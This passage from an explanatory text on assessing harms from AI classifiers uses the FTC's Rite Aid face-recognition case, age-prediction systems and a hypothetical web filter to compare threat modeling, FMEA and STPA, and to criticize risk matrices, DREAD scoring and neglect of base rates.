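Lists like this can come from research as well as from a company's experience. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 papers and other documents and sorts the harms in them into five themes. Two are the allocative and representational harms that Galinkin borrowed from Crawford. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some people because of who they are, as with the Somali pages. The other two are interpersonal harms and harms to society. About four-fifths of the papers described more than one type of harm, so a team that finds one type in its system should probably look for others.

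Shelby and colleagues distinguish taxonomies of harm from taxonomies of failure. A list of ways a system can fail helps engineers examine its parts, but often doesn't help much in working out who gets hurt. If the team starts the filter's table from people alone, it may overlook failures. Using both approaches takes more work but covers more.

A checklist can also mislead a team, which may complete every entry and still miss the most obvious victim. Under "Economic loss", Microsoft lists credit discrimination, unequal prices, exploitation and the devaluation of expertise. None of these covers an honest shop that loses visitors because its site is blocked by mistake, although that is the first harm in Microsoft's own website-blocking example.

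Teams can also write "not applicable" too easily. One prompt in Microsoft's Impact Assessment Guide covers whether the system works better or worse for some demographic groups, and the guide marks this harm as not applicable to the hospital system. Yet later in the guide, when the team looks for remedies for the low-income patients, it finds that the section on unequal performance fits them well. If Microsoft could make that mistake in a worked example, a busy team can too. A short reason beside each "not applicable" would let a reviewer challenge the judgment.

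Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that any classification directs attention to some issues and away from others. Their search terms, for example, included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" because those ideas dominate the field, so it isn't surprising that both became major themes. The taxonomy summarizes well what computing researchers have written about, but it won't include harms they haven't noticed. It is probably best to consult such a list after the team has made its own, so that it fills gaps without determining what the team thinks about first.

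### Rite Aid's face recognition

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a classifier it had used from 2012 to 2020. The classifier compared the faces of shoppers, captured by cameras in hundreds of stores, with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Rite Aid settled, so what follows is based on the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings.

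When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which according to the FTC meant that staff should ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. Only employees acted on the alerts, but the instruction left them little to decide. Staff followed innocent shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of their children, and sent some away without their medicines.

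The software made errors that should have been easy to notice. In one five-day period it matched one photograph to shoppers more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another photograph that produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area.

The FTC's list of what Rite Aid failed to do corresponds closely to the questions a team would ask about the web filter:

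| Question | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| What does a false match do to the shopper? | Rite Aid didn't consider the risk or try to reduce it |
| Which groups face more false matches? | It ignored the higher risks to some shoppers because of their race or gender |
| How often is the software wrong? | It neither tested the software before using it nor asked the suppliers for test results |
| Are the photographs good enough? | It regularly broke its own rules on image quality |
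| Do staff know that an alert can be wrong? | The training materials mentioned false matches briefly or not at all |
| How will mistakes come to light? | It didn't keep track of false matches or of what staff did in response |

One supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The later version of the software let employees report a bad match, but Rite Aid didn't make sure that they did, so the feature was of little use as a safeguard.

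Rite Aid's system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Rite Aid had also put the cameras disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group, so even software that was equally accurate for all shoppers would have exposed more Black and Asian shoppers to its mistakes. A team therefore needs to consider both where it will install a system and how well it works.

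A correct match could be unjust too. The watchlist recorded people Rite Aid believed had done something wrong, and Rite Aid's managers told store security to add as many as possible. Staff could eject someone the software had correctly identified but who had never stolen anything.

The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, and required it to delete the photographs and anything it had built from them. If the company uses another automated system of this kind, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, answer their complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it can't control the risks.

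### Guessing users' ages

Online services have recently started using classifiers on a much larger scale to work out which users are children. The Los Angeles Times' *How Meta, Google and TikTok are racing to guess your child's age* (2026) reports that in 2025 Google began estimating YouTube users' ages from what they watch. Meta looks at birthday posts, friendships, login times and photographs. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a model for ChatGPT that uses signs such as the age of the account and the times of day a user is active. When it estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT automatically restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

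The term "false positive" is ambiguous here. ChatGPT's model detects minors, so by the usual convention a false positive is an adult classified as a minor. The Los Angeles Times uses the term for the opposite error, a minor classified as an adult, when it describes the error targets that Meta accepted in an $18 billion settlement with American states. Two engineers could agree to reduce false positives and then adjust the threshold in opposite directions, so it is safer to describe each error in words.

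Companies have published little about how often these models are wrong. OpenAI's announcement includes no error rate. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. That figure doesn't cover adults classed as minors. OpenAI restricts an account whenever it isn't confident of the user's age, which should let fewer minors through but restrict more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were given the teenage version.

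When Discord, a messaging service popular with gamers, introduced its age verification system in September 2026, it told users that more than 90% of them wouldn't have to confirm their age, according to GamesRadar+'s *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway*. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a 14-year-old whom the model mistakes for an adult also counts toward the 90%. Discord had promised to publish its method before the worldwide launch.

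Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts* reports that the gaming site Roblox gives an average error of 1.4 years for software that estimates the age of users under 18 from their faces. That is close to the best result for teenagers in independent tests by the US standards institute NIST, an average error of 1.45 years for ages 13 to 17 in November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*.

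You can't tell from an average error in years how many people end up on the wrong side of a limit. Roblox lifts most restrictions at 16, so a one-year error matters a great deal at 15 but hardly at all at 11. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* adds that the average hides the direction of the errors. In the NIST results, programs tend to overestimate young people's ages, which lets more of them through. Leading programs also tend to overestimate the ages of East Africans, which isn't generally true of East Europeans. As a result, East African teenagers may get less protection, and East European adults may face more extra checks.

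Services can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. A shop that sells alcohol to people over 21 might accept anyone who looks at least 25 and ask everyone else for identification. For one leading program, raising that cut-off to 28 reduced the share of 20-year-olds wrongly accepted from 12.0% to 3.1%, but it also means more people in their twenties have to show identification.

How much a wrong guess matters depends on how easily the person can correct it. OpenAI promised adults a fast, simple way to do so by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* now states that verification isn't available to every account, although adults moved to the teenage version by an updated prediction can use it at any time. Discord also asks adults it has wrongly labeled as teenagers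 for proof such as an identity document. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that people must choose between a face scan or identity check and a more restricted account. People who have no identity document, or are afraid to send one, have little practical way to appeal.

The consequences can be worse than a restricted account. Australia has barred under-16s from major social media since December 2025. IBTimes UK's *Meta Removes 1.5 Million Under-16 Accounts* (2026) says a mistaken removal means losing messages, photographs and communities while trying to prove one's age. Meta hasn't disclosed how many eligible people it has removed by mistake. One Australian wrote on Reddit that the identity-checking company rejected their document and then refused further attempts, though nobody has verified the story.

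Making it easy to correct a wrong result also helps children get around the check. Australia's online safety regulator found that some platforms let under-16s repeat a face scan, sometimes more than ten times, until it estimated their age as 16 or over. Roblox lets users it has estimated to be adults reset the check once, and lets a parent correct a child's age once. This kind of limit stops a child from retrying until the software wrongly passes them, but an adult whom the software misjudges twice will need to show a document.

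The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) judges age checks by four criteria: accuracy, resistance to circumvention, whether eligible people can still get in, and privacy. Privacy belongs on the list because even a correct result can intrude on it. Meta has to analyze an adult's posts and friendships to identify that person as an adult. A mistake about one user can also affect others, because under its American settlement, when Meta removes somebody it believes to be under 13, it will check the ages of that person's friends.

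The filter's table would have prompted a team to ask about nearly all of this before launch. Microsoft's Impact Assessment Guide had described a similar problem in 2022, when it gave estimating age from a face as an example of a technology unsuitable for checking legal age in sales of controlled substances.

### Who should take part

Microsoft suggests that developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers do harms modeling together. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), the form that goes with the guide, has reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed. Drawing on varied expertise is better than leaving the work to one engineer, but the intended contributors are all members of the team. Microsoft also advises teams to seek more information from the people they have identified as at risk, but a team following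 that advice will consult only people whose problems it has already thought of.

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that developers and researchers are often too far from the people affected to recognize some harms. Users of image generators have pointed out problems that specialists had overlooked, such as stereotyped pictures of non-Western cultures and a lack of disabled people. Cha is writing about systems that adapt their output to each user, and accepts that systems with repeatable outputs are easier to test from outside. The web filter's developers can measure wrongful blocks in each language without interviewing anyone.

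The developers can't measure how much harm a block does, however. A shop's owner could tell them that half the year's sales come in the week before a festival, so a block that takes five days to lift does far more harm in that week than in any other. An employee could tell them that nobody reports a wrongly blocked page about debt or illness, because the report would show the employer what they had been reading. Without knowing this, the developers might see few reports and conclude that the filter makes few mistakes on such pages.

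Inviting one or two people to a meeting isn't enough. Cha warns that members of the same group can disagree about what harms them, and that a few prominent people can drown out the rest. Teams often consult a community only during design, but some harms appear only once the system is in use. Asking for more help also takes time, and often private information, from people who are already worse off. The operator could pay the shop owners and employees it consults, and ask them again a few months after release.

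Even then, people can complain about a harm only if they know what caused it. Rite Aid didn't tell shoppers about the face recognition and instructed employees not to reveal it, so a shopper whom staff threw out had no reason to suspect that software was involved. The owner of a blocked shop doesn't know the cause either. The filter's operator could notify the owner of every page it blocks, but scammers would also get the notice and know when to move to a new address.

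## Whether hazard analysis does the job better

A safety engineer would see the team's table of people and results for the web filter as a rough hazard analysis, a search for conditions in which a system could harm its surroundings. The table doesn't come from any standard method of threat modeling, and the engineer might wonder why the team hadn't used an established method of hazard analysis. Heidy Khlaaf argues for using one in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which she wrote in 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits.

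Like Bloomfield and colleagues, Khlaaf defines security as protecting a system from its surroundings, and safety as protecting the surroundings from the system. A wrongful block harms the surroundings, so she would have the team use safety methods. She would keep threat modeling as one part of a larger safety assessment, because attacks can lead to harm and she therefore regards a threat as one type of hazard.

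Khlaaf's objection depends partly on what "threat modeling" means. Shostack's question about what can go wrong doesn't mention attackers, and Galinkin deliberately included harms that don't involve them. But Khlaaf is describing what security teams usually do under that name, and Microsoft's 2019 guidance supports her description, since all its examples of customer harm involved an attacker.

She also criticizes the scoring schemes that security teams use. Some people had proposed inviting outsiders to report harms from AI systems and ranking the reports with DREAD, which scores a weakness on factors such as how much damage it could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Khlaaf objects that such scores are subjective and lack academic rigor, and that DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the whole design. The filter's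 tendency to block new shops isn't a vulnerability in any one component, so it would be hard to score.

This is a better argument against DREAD than against threat modeling, because a team can look for threats without scoring them that way. One of the two works Khlaaf cites against such scoring is Shostack's own account of threat modeling at Microsoft.

### Harm from a system that meets its specification

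Khlaaf complains that AI developers often consider a system safe if it does what they intended. Safety engineers assume that a system can work as intended and still hurt someone, so they write separate safety requirements. In her example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn, but it could meet that requirement by cutting in front of a cyclist. She therefore adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone traveling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared.

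The web filter's specification might require it to block every page with a score above 0.9. The filter meets that specification even when it blocks an honest shop's page that scores 0.93. A safety requirement could require the operator to give site owners a way to complain and to review each complaint within four hours. A team using STRIDE would have no particular reason to include this requirement.

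Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the idea to the organization around a system. They point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because harm can come from how components, staff and incentives interact. One of their examples is the health-care algorithm that predicted spending. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't realize that choosing spending as the target hid it.

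### Going part by part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established method that engineers have used on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe its steps. The team lists what each part should do, how it could fail, what the effect would be, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. It then scores the failures and decides which to work on first. Here are four entries for the filter:

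| Part | Failure | Effect | Possible cause | How the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring service | Returns no scores | The gateway blocks every page | Too many requests at once | Complaints within minutes |
| Log | Stops recording | Nobody can trace a wrongful block | A full disk | An automatic alert, if someone set one up |
| Report form | Loses users' reports | Wrongly blocked pages stay blocked | A faulty software update | Perhaps never, because it looks as if the filter is making fewer mistakes |
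| Classifier | Gives an honest shop a high score | The shop loses visitors | No part is broken | A complaint, if any user bothers |

Khlaaf rejects FMEA for AI because of cases like the last one. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random but at measurable rates. If a type of disk fails once in five years on average, the operator can plan for that. Software fails because of a flaw in its design, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. The classifier will block the same honest shop every time someone tries to visit it. Such flaws are also harder to find in a model than in ordinary software, because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

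She also objects that FMEA covers defects in single parts, so it can miss harms that arise from a combination of them. For example, an outage of the scoring service could trigger the school's suspension rule. A careful analyst might notice this when filling in the "effect" column, but the method doesn't prompt them to look for it.

These are good reasons not to rely on FMEA alone. But a team can fill in a table like this without knowing any failure rates, and the entry about lost reports describes a serious fault that is easy to overlook.

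### Looking for unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems in which, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) puts it, correctly functioning components interact unsafely. The method has four steps:

- List what people could lose, and the conditions (hazards) that could lead to those losses.
- Draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organization. Arrows pointing down represent control actions, and arrows pointing up represent the feedback that controllers receive.
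- For each control action, work out when it would be unsafe.
- Work out why that might happen, and add safeguards.

On the filter's diagram, the blocking program controls which pages open, the administrators control the threshold, and the operator's reviewers can exempt a page from blocking. The last of these actions can go wrong in four ways:

| How the action goes wrong | Result | Why it might happen |
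|---|---|---|
| Nobody exempts the page | An honest shop stays blocked | The owner has no way to tell the operator |
| A reviewer exempts the wrong page | A scam page opens | The reviewer can't read the page's language and trusts the user's report |
| A reviewer exempts the page too late | The shop misses its busiest week | Reviewers deal with reports in order of arrival |
| The exemption ends too soon | The filter blocks the shop again | The monthly update erases the list of exemptions |

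The fault in the last row could go undetected through a lot of testing. The reviewer corrected the mistake properly, and the update installed a new classifier as planned. The correction and the update conflict only when one follows the other, so the team has to think about how long an exemption needs to last.

The diagram also lacks an upward arrow from the website owners to the operator. A team using a data-flow diagram examines the data that moves and may never notice missing information. With STPA, the team asks what each controller needs to know to act safely. In this case, the reviewers need to know that a shop is losing customers.

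Even the direction of the arrows can be uncertain with AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a medical warning system that advises a doctor. If the hospital requires doctors to follow its advice, the system is effectively controlling them. Rite Aid's "Approach and Identify" instruction gave its software similar control over store staff.

### Defining the operating conditions

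Khlaaf's own proposal begins with the conditions the makers designed the system for. Engineers of self-driving cars call these the operational design domain. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, so its makers have to say where and when it should drive.

Khlaaf wants AI teams to define these conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or language, and assets such as data and equipment. The team then considers what could go wrong under combinations of these conditions. One of her examples combines a skin cancer classifier with patients who aren't white. If the training data contain too few images of darker skin, the classifier may miss cancers in these patients.

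Suppose the filter's operator designed and tested it for adults in offices who read English and French. If a school buys it, the users are children, the blocked pages may be homework, and an administrator may turn on the suspension rule. If the students read Somali, the classifier may have seen few pages in their language. The operator can design the product to account for some of these differences, for example by showing a warning instead of blocking pages in untested languages.

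Khlaaf's list of people includes those who label the training data, and another of her worked entries covers the distress of a labeler who has to read hateful material. The filter's team had overlooked this kind of harm until it consulted Microsoft's list.

Kroll and colleagues describe what can happen when engineers move a component to new conditions without enough care. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well on a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently on the airliner, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

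The weakest part of Khlaaf's proposal is how it ranks hazards. She uses an index that combines severity with probability, but admits that estimating the probability of AI failures is an unsolved problem. Her scores could therefore be as subjective as the security scores she criticizes. Her method also requires a separate assessment for each use of a system, which is manageable for a web filter but much harder for a general-purpose model.

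### What happened when people tried these methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tire to explain FMEA and a new surgical technique to explain STPA. Participants then gave their first impressions and described how they would use the method on a system they had assessed before.

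Participants in the study strongly agreed that hazard analysis methods such as FMEA and STPA would add useful structure to their work. They thought FMEA paid too little attention to how people interact with a system, and liked that STPA starts with the people affected. But many already knew processes similar to FMEA, while STPA was less familiar, and they wanted evidence that STPA worked before trying it. A product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and none completed an analysis, so the study is better evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods than about whether the methods find real problems.

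Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three AI systems: one that warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, one that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani carried out all three analyses. Preparation ranged from a meeting and a published paper for the sepsis system to eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators.

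The sepsis analysis found that a doctor might trust a warning too much or misunderstand it, and then misdiagnose the baby. A test of the model's accuracy or fairness could miss this, because the harm depends on what the doctor does with the warning. The image generators had safety filters much like the web filter, and these could block harmless pictures or let harmful ones through. The analysis of the generators traced a badly chosen threshold to causes such as a review team that had too little time before launch.

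These findings are plausible, but they come from the people developing the adapted method. They checked the hazards against other research and with experts, though. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's views, and recommend having several people do the analysis and compare their lists.

Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, show how much difference a second analyst can make. They adapted a simpler kind of hazard analysis to fairness in hiring. Twelve academics discussed it in two focus groups and found it clear, though some worried that judging likelihood and impact was subjective. Two researchers then separately analyzed how a European manufacturer and a Swiss university school recruit staff:

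| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the final list | 15 | 14 |
| Found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Found only by one analyst | 2 | 3 |
| Found only by the other | 6 | 5 |

At each organization, the analyst who found fewer hazards would have listed only nine. The analysts knew the method well, so people new to it might agree even less.

One hazard at the university could cause harm even if no part of the system is broken. If staff use a language model to write interview questions, candidates who practice with the same model may have an advantage. A team could examine the model and the interview separately and find nothing wrong with either.

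Three human resources practitioners from the two organizations reviewed the results. The manufacturer's representative accepted most of the hazards but rejected one of the remedies, a standard application form, as too impersonal. The university's practitioners corrected the analysts about who was responsible for overseeing appointments. They also raised a risk from informal and exceptional cases in what they called the "messy world around these processes". The analysis had missed this risk, because a hazard analysis, like a threat model, can easily omit whatever isn't on the diagram.

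Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o, now an old language model, to speed up STPA. They analyzed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and identified 20 kinds of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. GPT-4o produced the hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and helped merge them into 50. The researchers worked through safeguards for only three of those. They noticed, for instance, that they had designed a monitoring dashboard without making sure anyone would keep looking at it.

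Hong and colleagues admit that their analysis quickly became unmanageable. By contrast, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend listing four to six losses and no more than ten. Some of the hazards Hong and colleagues listed amounted only to missing features, such as poor personalization. A language model can easily produce a long list, but somebody still has to decide which items deserve attention. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary developers would do that well.

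None of these studies compared hazard analysis with threat modeling on the same system, so they can't show which finds more problems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites research in which STPA identified causes that unstructured methods may miss, but it also warns that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list. Threat modeling that starts from the four questions and a table of harms is more structured than brainstorming, so STPA may have less of an advantage over it.

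### Why a team might keep threat modeling

Familiarity is a good practical reason to choose threat modeling. Many security teams already do it, and they may find more problems with a method they use regularly than with a better one they never learn. This reason applies less to teams without security staff. The people Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed mostly described mapping possible harms, testing models and reviewing how product teams worked, so threat modeling might be almost as new to some of them as STPA.

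Attacks and accidents also often have the same cause. The filter blocks both the honest shop with the suspicious checkout code and the forum with the vandal's scam text because of a superficial resemblance. Requiring a second kind of evidence before an automatic block would reduce both problems, and a team that considers them together is more likely to see this.

A hazard analysis can cover attacks too, so that reason doesn't necessarily favor threat modeling. *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (2017) describes a hazard analysis for military missions that covers the consequences of a fault whether it arose within the system or an attacker created it. If a wrong decision could be disastrous, the team needs a safeguard against it whatever the cause.

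The best reason to connect the two kinds of analysis is that separate analyses can miss how an attack leads to harm. Suppose a shop's rival sends the operator hundreds of trivial complaints in the week before a festival. A security team might list this as denial of service and dismiss it because the filter keeps running. A safety team might list "a reviewer exempts the page too late" and assume from past weeks that delays are short. Only someone with both lists would realize that the rival can choose the week when the delay does the most damage.

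Several methods combine the analyses from the start. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* names STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to security, and FMVEA, which adds vulnerabilities to FMEA. A team that already has a threat model may not need to learn either. It can instead ask, for each unsafe control action, who would benefit from it and how they could cause it.

### Choosing a method for the filter

Threat modeling and STPA would each be likely to find some of the filter's problems that the other misses. "Threat modeling" here means examining the data-flow diagram with STRIDE and a catalogue of attacks, without the extra table of harms:

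| Problem | Threat modeling | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor copies the classifier by submitting thousands of pages | Finds it in the catalogue | Probably misses it, because every control action is correct |
| An attacker infers that a clinic's booking page was in the training data | Finds it in the catalogue | May list the loss of privacy, but not how it happens |
| The monthly update erases exemptions | Probably misses it, because it needs no attacker | Finds it by asking whether an exemption ends too soon |
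| A shop's owner can't contest a block | Probably misses it | Finds the missing feedback |
| Trivial complaints delay a shop's exemption | Finds the flood of complaints | Finds the delay |

The other methods fill smaller gaps. An FMEA is a good way to find a report form that silently loses reports, and defining the operating conditions prompts the operator to ask whether a filter meant for offices suits a school.

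The choice between threat modeling and STPA depends mostly on what the system does automatically and who can influence it. Threat modeling with a list of harms is probably enough for a version of the filter that only shows a warning, since users can dismiss mistaken warnings. STPA makes more sense for the hypothetical hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, because outsiders supply little of its data and much of the danger comes from how staff use the predictions. The hospital still has to protect its patient records, but its existing security staff can do that.

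The filter as designed needs both, because strangers write the pages it reads, no one checks its blocks before they take effect, and the owners of blocked sites can't appeal. The team doesn't need to apply STPA to every part of the filter, though, and could start with the three actions that seem likely to do the most harm if they go wrong: exempting a page, retraining the classifier and suspending a student. Two people should analyze these actions separately, compare their lists, and then go through the results with whoever wrote the threat model.

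## Ranking the findings and deciding what to do

The web filter's team now has a list of attacks, a table of harms and several actions that could go wrong. It can't fix everything before release, so it has to decide what to work on first and which problems to accept.

The usual method is to multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is. This works well when both are real quantities. If an event costs $1,000 and happens 50 times a year, the team can expect to lose $50,000 a year and can compare that with other yearly losses. Some industries set safety limits in similar terms. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable,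 and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

Software teams rarely have figures like these. They usually rate severity and likelihood on a scale such as 1 to 5, then multiply the ratings or look them up in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority to each pair of ratings.

### Why multiplying ratings goes wrong

Ratings of this kind are ordinal, so they put things in order but don't show how far apart they are. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 such problems, many of which come from treating ranks as amounts. Krisper points out that people multiply 3 by 2 when those numbers stand for "high risk" and "moderate impact", although nobody would try to multiply the words themselves.

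Krisper compares a car that leaks half a liter of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 liters every six months. On his four-point scales, the car rates 2 for leak size and 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. The plane rates 4 and 1, for a score of 4. The car ranks as worse, although the plane leaks 200 liters a year. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 liters a year, but half a liter a week is only 26, so the ranking is even more misleading than he says.

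A matrix can also underrate small, frequent losses. In an example that Krisper borrows from the risk analyst Tony Cox, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. An American military standard would give the second machine the higher priority, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week. Like the first machine's spills, most of the filter's wrongful blocks are minor, but they happen all day.

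Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A classifier's harms often follow that pattern, with thousands of people losing a page for a few minutes and occasionally somebody losing a business.

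Matrices are still popular. A search of papers published since 2000, described in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, found 68 that recommended and demonstrated them as best practice. Cox advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them, while Krisper would replace them with estimates in real units that include a range of uncertainty. He admits that people rarely find out whether they estimated a risk well, because years may pass before it turns into an event.

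Krisper also criticizes the FMEA score, which multiplies severity and likelihood by a rating for how hard the failure is to detect. He objects that being easy to detect doesn't make a failure less dangerous. That seems too strict for the filter. An outage that brings complaints within minutes will probably end sooner than a faulty report form that nobody notices, so detection affects the total harm. But multiplying three ranks is still a poor way to measure that harm.

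### DREAD and the trouble with scores

DREAD, the scoring scheme that Khlaaf criticized, rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and often averages the five ratings. Microsoft added it to threat modeling because people felt the process needed some kind of risk management. Shostack thought DREAD made a judgment look like a calculation by adding numbers without defining their scales.

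Defining the scales doesn't necessarily help. *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a textbook chapter, gives a threat 6 points if it affects a few users, 8 if it affects administrators and 10 if it affects everyone. This scale mixes the number of people with their importance. The owner of a blocked shop isn't a user of the filter, so a strict reader would give the harm to the owner 0 points. Exploitability and discoverability also make little sense when nobody is attacking.

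The Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* adds several practical complaints. People rating the same bug often disagree, especially in the middle of the scale, which matters a great deal if the team fixes only bugs that score above 6.5. A bug's discoverability can also jump from 1 to 10 overnight because somebody publishes it, which would raise an average score of 5.5 to 7.3 even though the software hasn't changed. Microsoft repeatedly found that DREAD gave different results from the system it used for bugs reported by outsiders. It switched to a "bug bar", which sets out in advance how serious each type of bug is.

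DREAD also leaves out the effort and side effects of a fix. A team may decide not to fix a bug that scores 10 because the fix would remove an important feature, and a bug that looks harmless is still worth fixing if it takes only five minutes.

More recent methods still depend on judgment. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes a way to score weaknesses in tests used to compare AI models. Its likelihood scores come from evidence, expert judgment and experience, but they all start at 1.0, and a test's makers can lower a score only by doing something about the problem. The filter's team could borrow this rule by assuming that each harm will happen until someone has measured or reduced it.

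### Should impact alone decide priority?

In 2026 Microsoft argued that ranking risks by multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for systems with huge numbers of users. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, and multiplying by such a small likelihood creates "false comfort". Microsoft proposes ranking risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. A team might handle rare but severe failures through human review, whereas frequent ones need automatic controls. Every threat needs a response plan, however unlikely it is.

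Microsoft's argument against multiplying severity by probability is a good reason to count failures per day, but not a good reason to stop multiplying. If the filter checks 50 million visits a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 50 times a day. A team that multiplies the severity by 0.000001 may overlook that failure because it has forgotten how many visits there are, but it won't if it multiplies by 50 instead.

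Ranking by impact alone is also ambiguous, because "impact" could mean the harm from one event or from all of them together. Most wrongful blocks delay someone by a few minutes, so if the team ranks single events, the filter's most common harm will be near the bottom of the list. If the team ranks total harm, it has to count the events, which means considering likelihood again. An imaginative team can also connect almost any failure to a death, for example by supposing that the filter wrongly blocks a page on treating poisoning. If the team does this for twenty failures, all twenty will tie for first place.

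Microsoft's rule makes more sense for attacks, because an attacker can cause an otherwise rare failure at will. A team that ranks attacks by impact won't dismiss one merely because nobody has tried it yet.

The industry group SAFECode separates severity from priority more sharply. In its *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023), severity measures a security bug's impact, while priority is a subjective judgment of how soon to fix it, which can take the cost of the fix into account. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* is also milder than the proposal and has teams use both impact and likelihood to plan their response.

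The filter's team could reasonably combine these approaches by writing a response plan for every severe harm, however rare, and ranking the rest by how much harm they do in a day. The other half of Microsoft's proposal, matching the response to how often a harm occurs, makes sense because a person can review 50 cases a day but not 250,000.

### A day of the filter's decisions

The figures for the filter are invented, but similar ones could apply to a real product. The filter checks 50 million page visits a day, of which 100,000 are to malicious pages. Its classifier catches 95% of those 100,000 visits and wrongly flags 0.5% of visits to other pages.

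| | Malicious visits | Harmless visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95,000 | 249,500 | 344,500 |
| Allowed | 5,000 | 49,650,500 | 49,655,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 49,900,000 | 50,000,000 |

A false positive rate of 0.5% sounds excellent, but about 72% of the blocks are wrong. The reason is that harmless visits outnumber malicious ones by 499 to 1, so even a tiny share of them is a large number. If *b* is the share of visits that are malicious (the base rate), *c* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

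share of blocks that are wrong = (1 − *b*) × *f* / [(1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *c*]

The filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.19% for half of its blocks to be correct, and about 0.02% for nine in ten.

People often overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even detection software that caught every trace could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real.

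Researchers still make the mistake. *A Lightweight Hybrid MLP-Based Framework for Real-Time Phishing URL Detection* (2026) calls a false positive rate of 1.26% "operationally acceptable". Half of the addresses in its test set led to phishing pages, so only about 1% of the detector's alarms were wrong. If the detector had the same error rates on the filter's traffic, about 86% of its alarms would be wrong.

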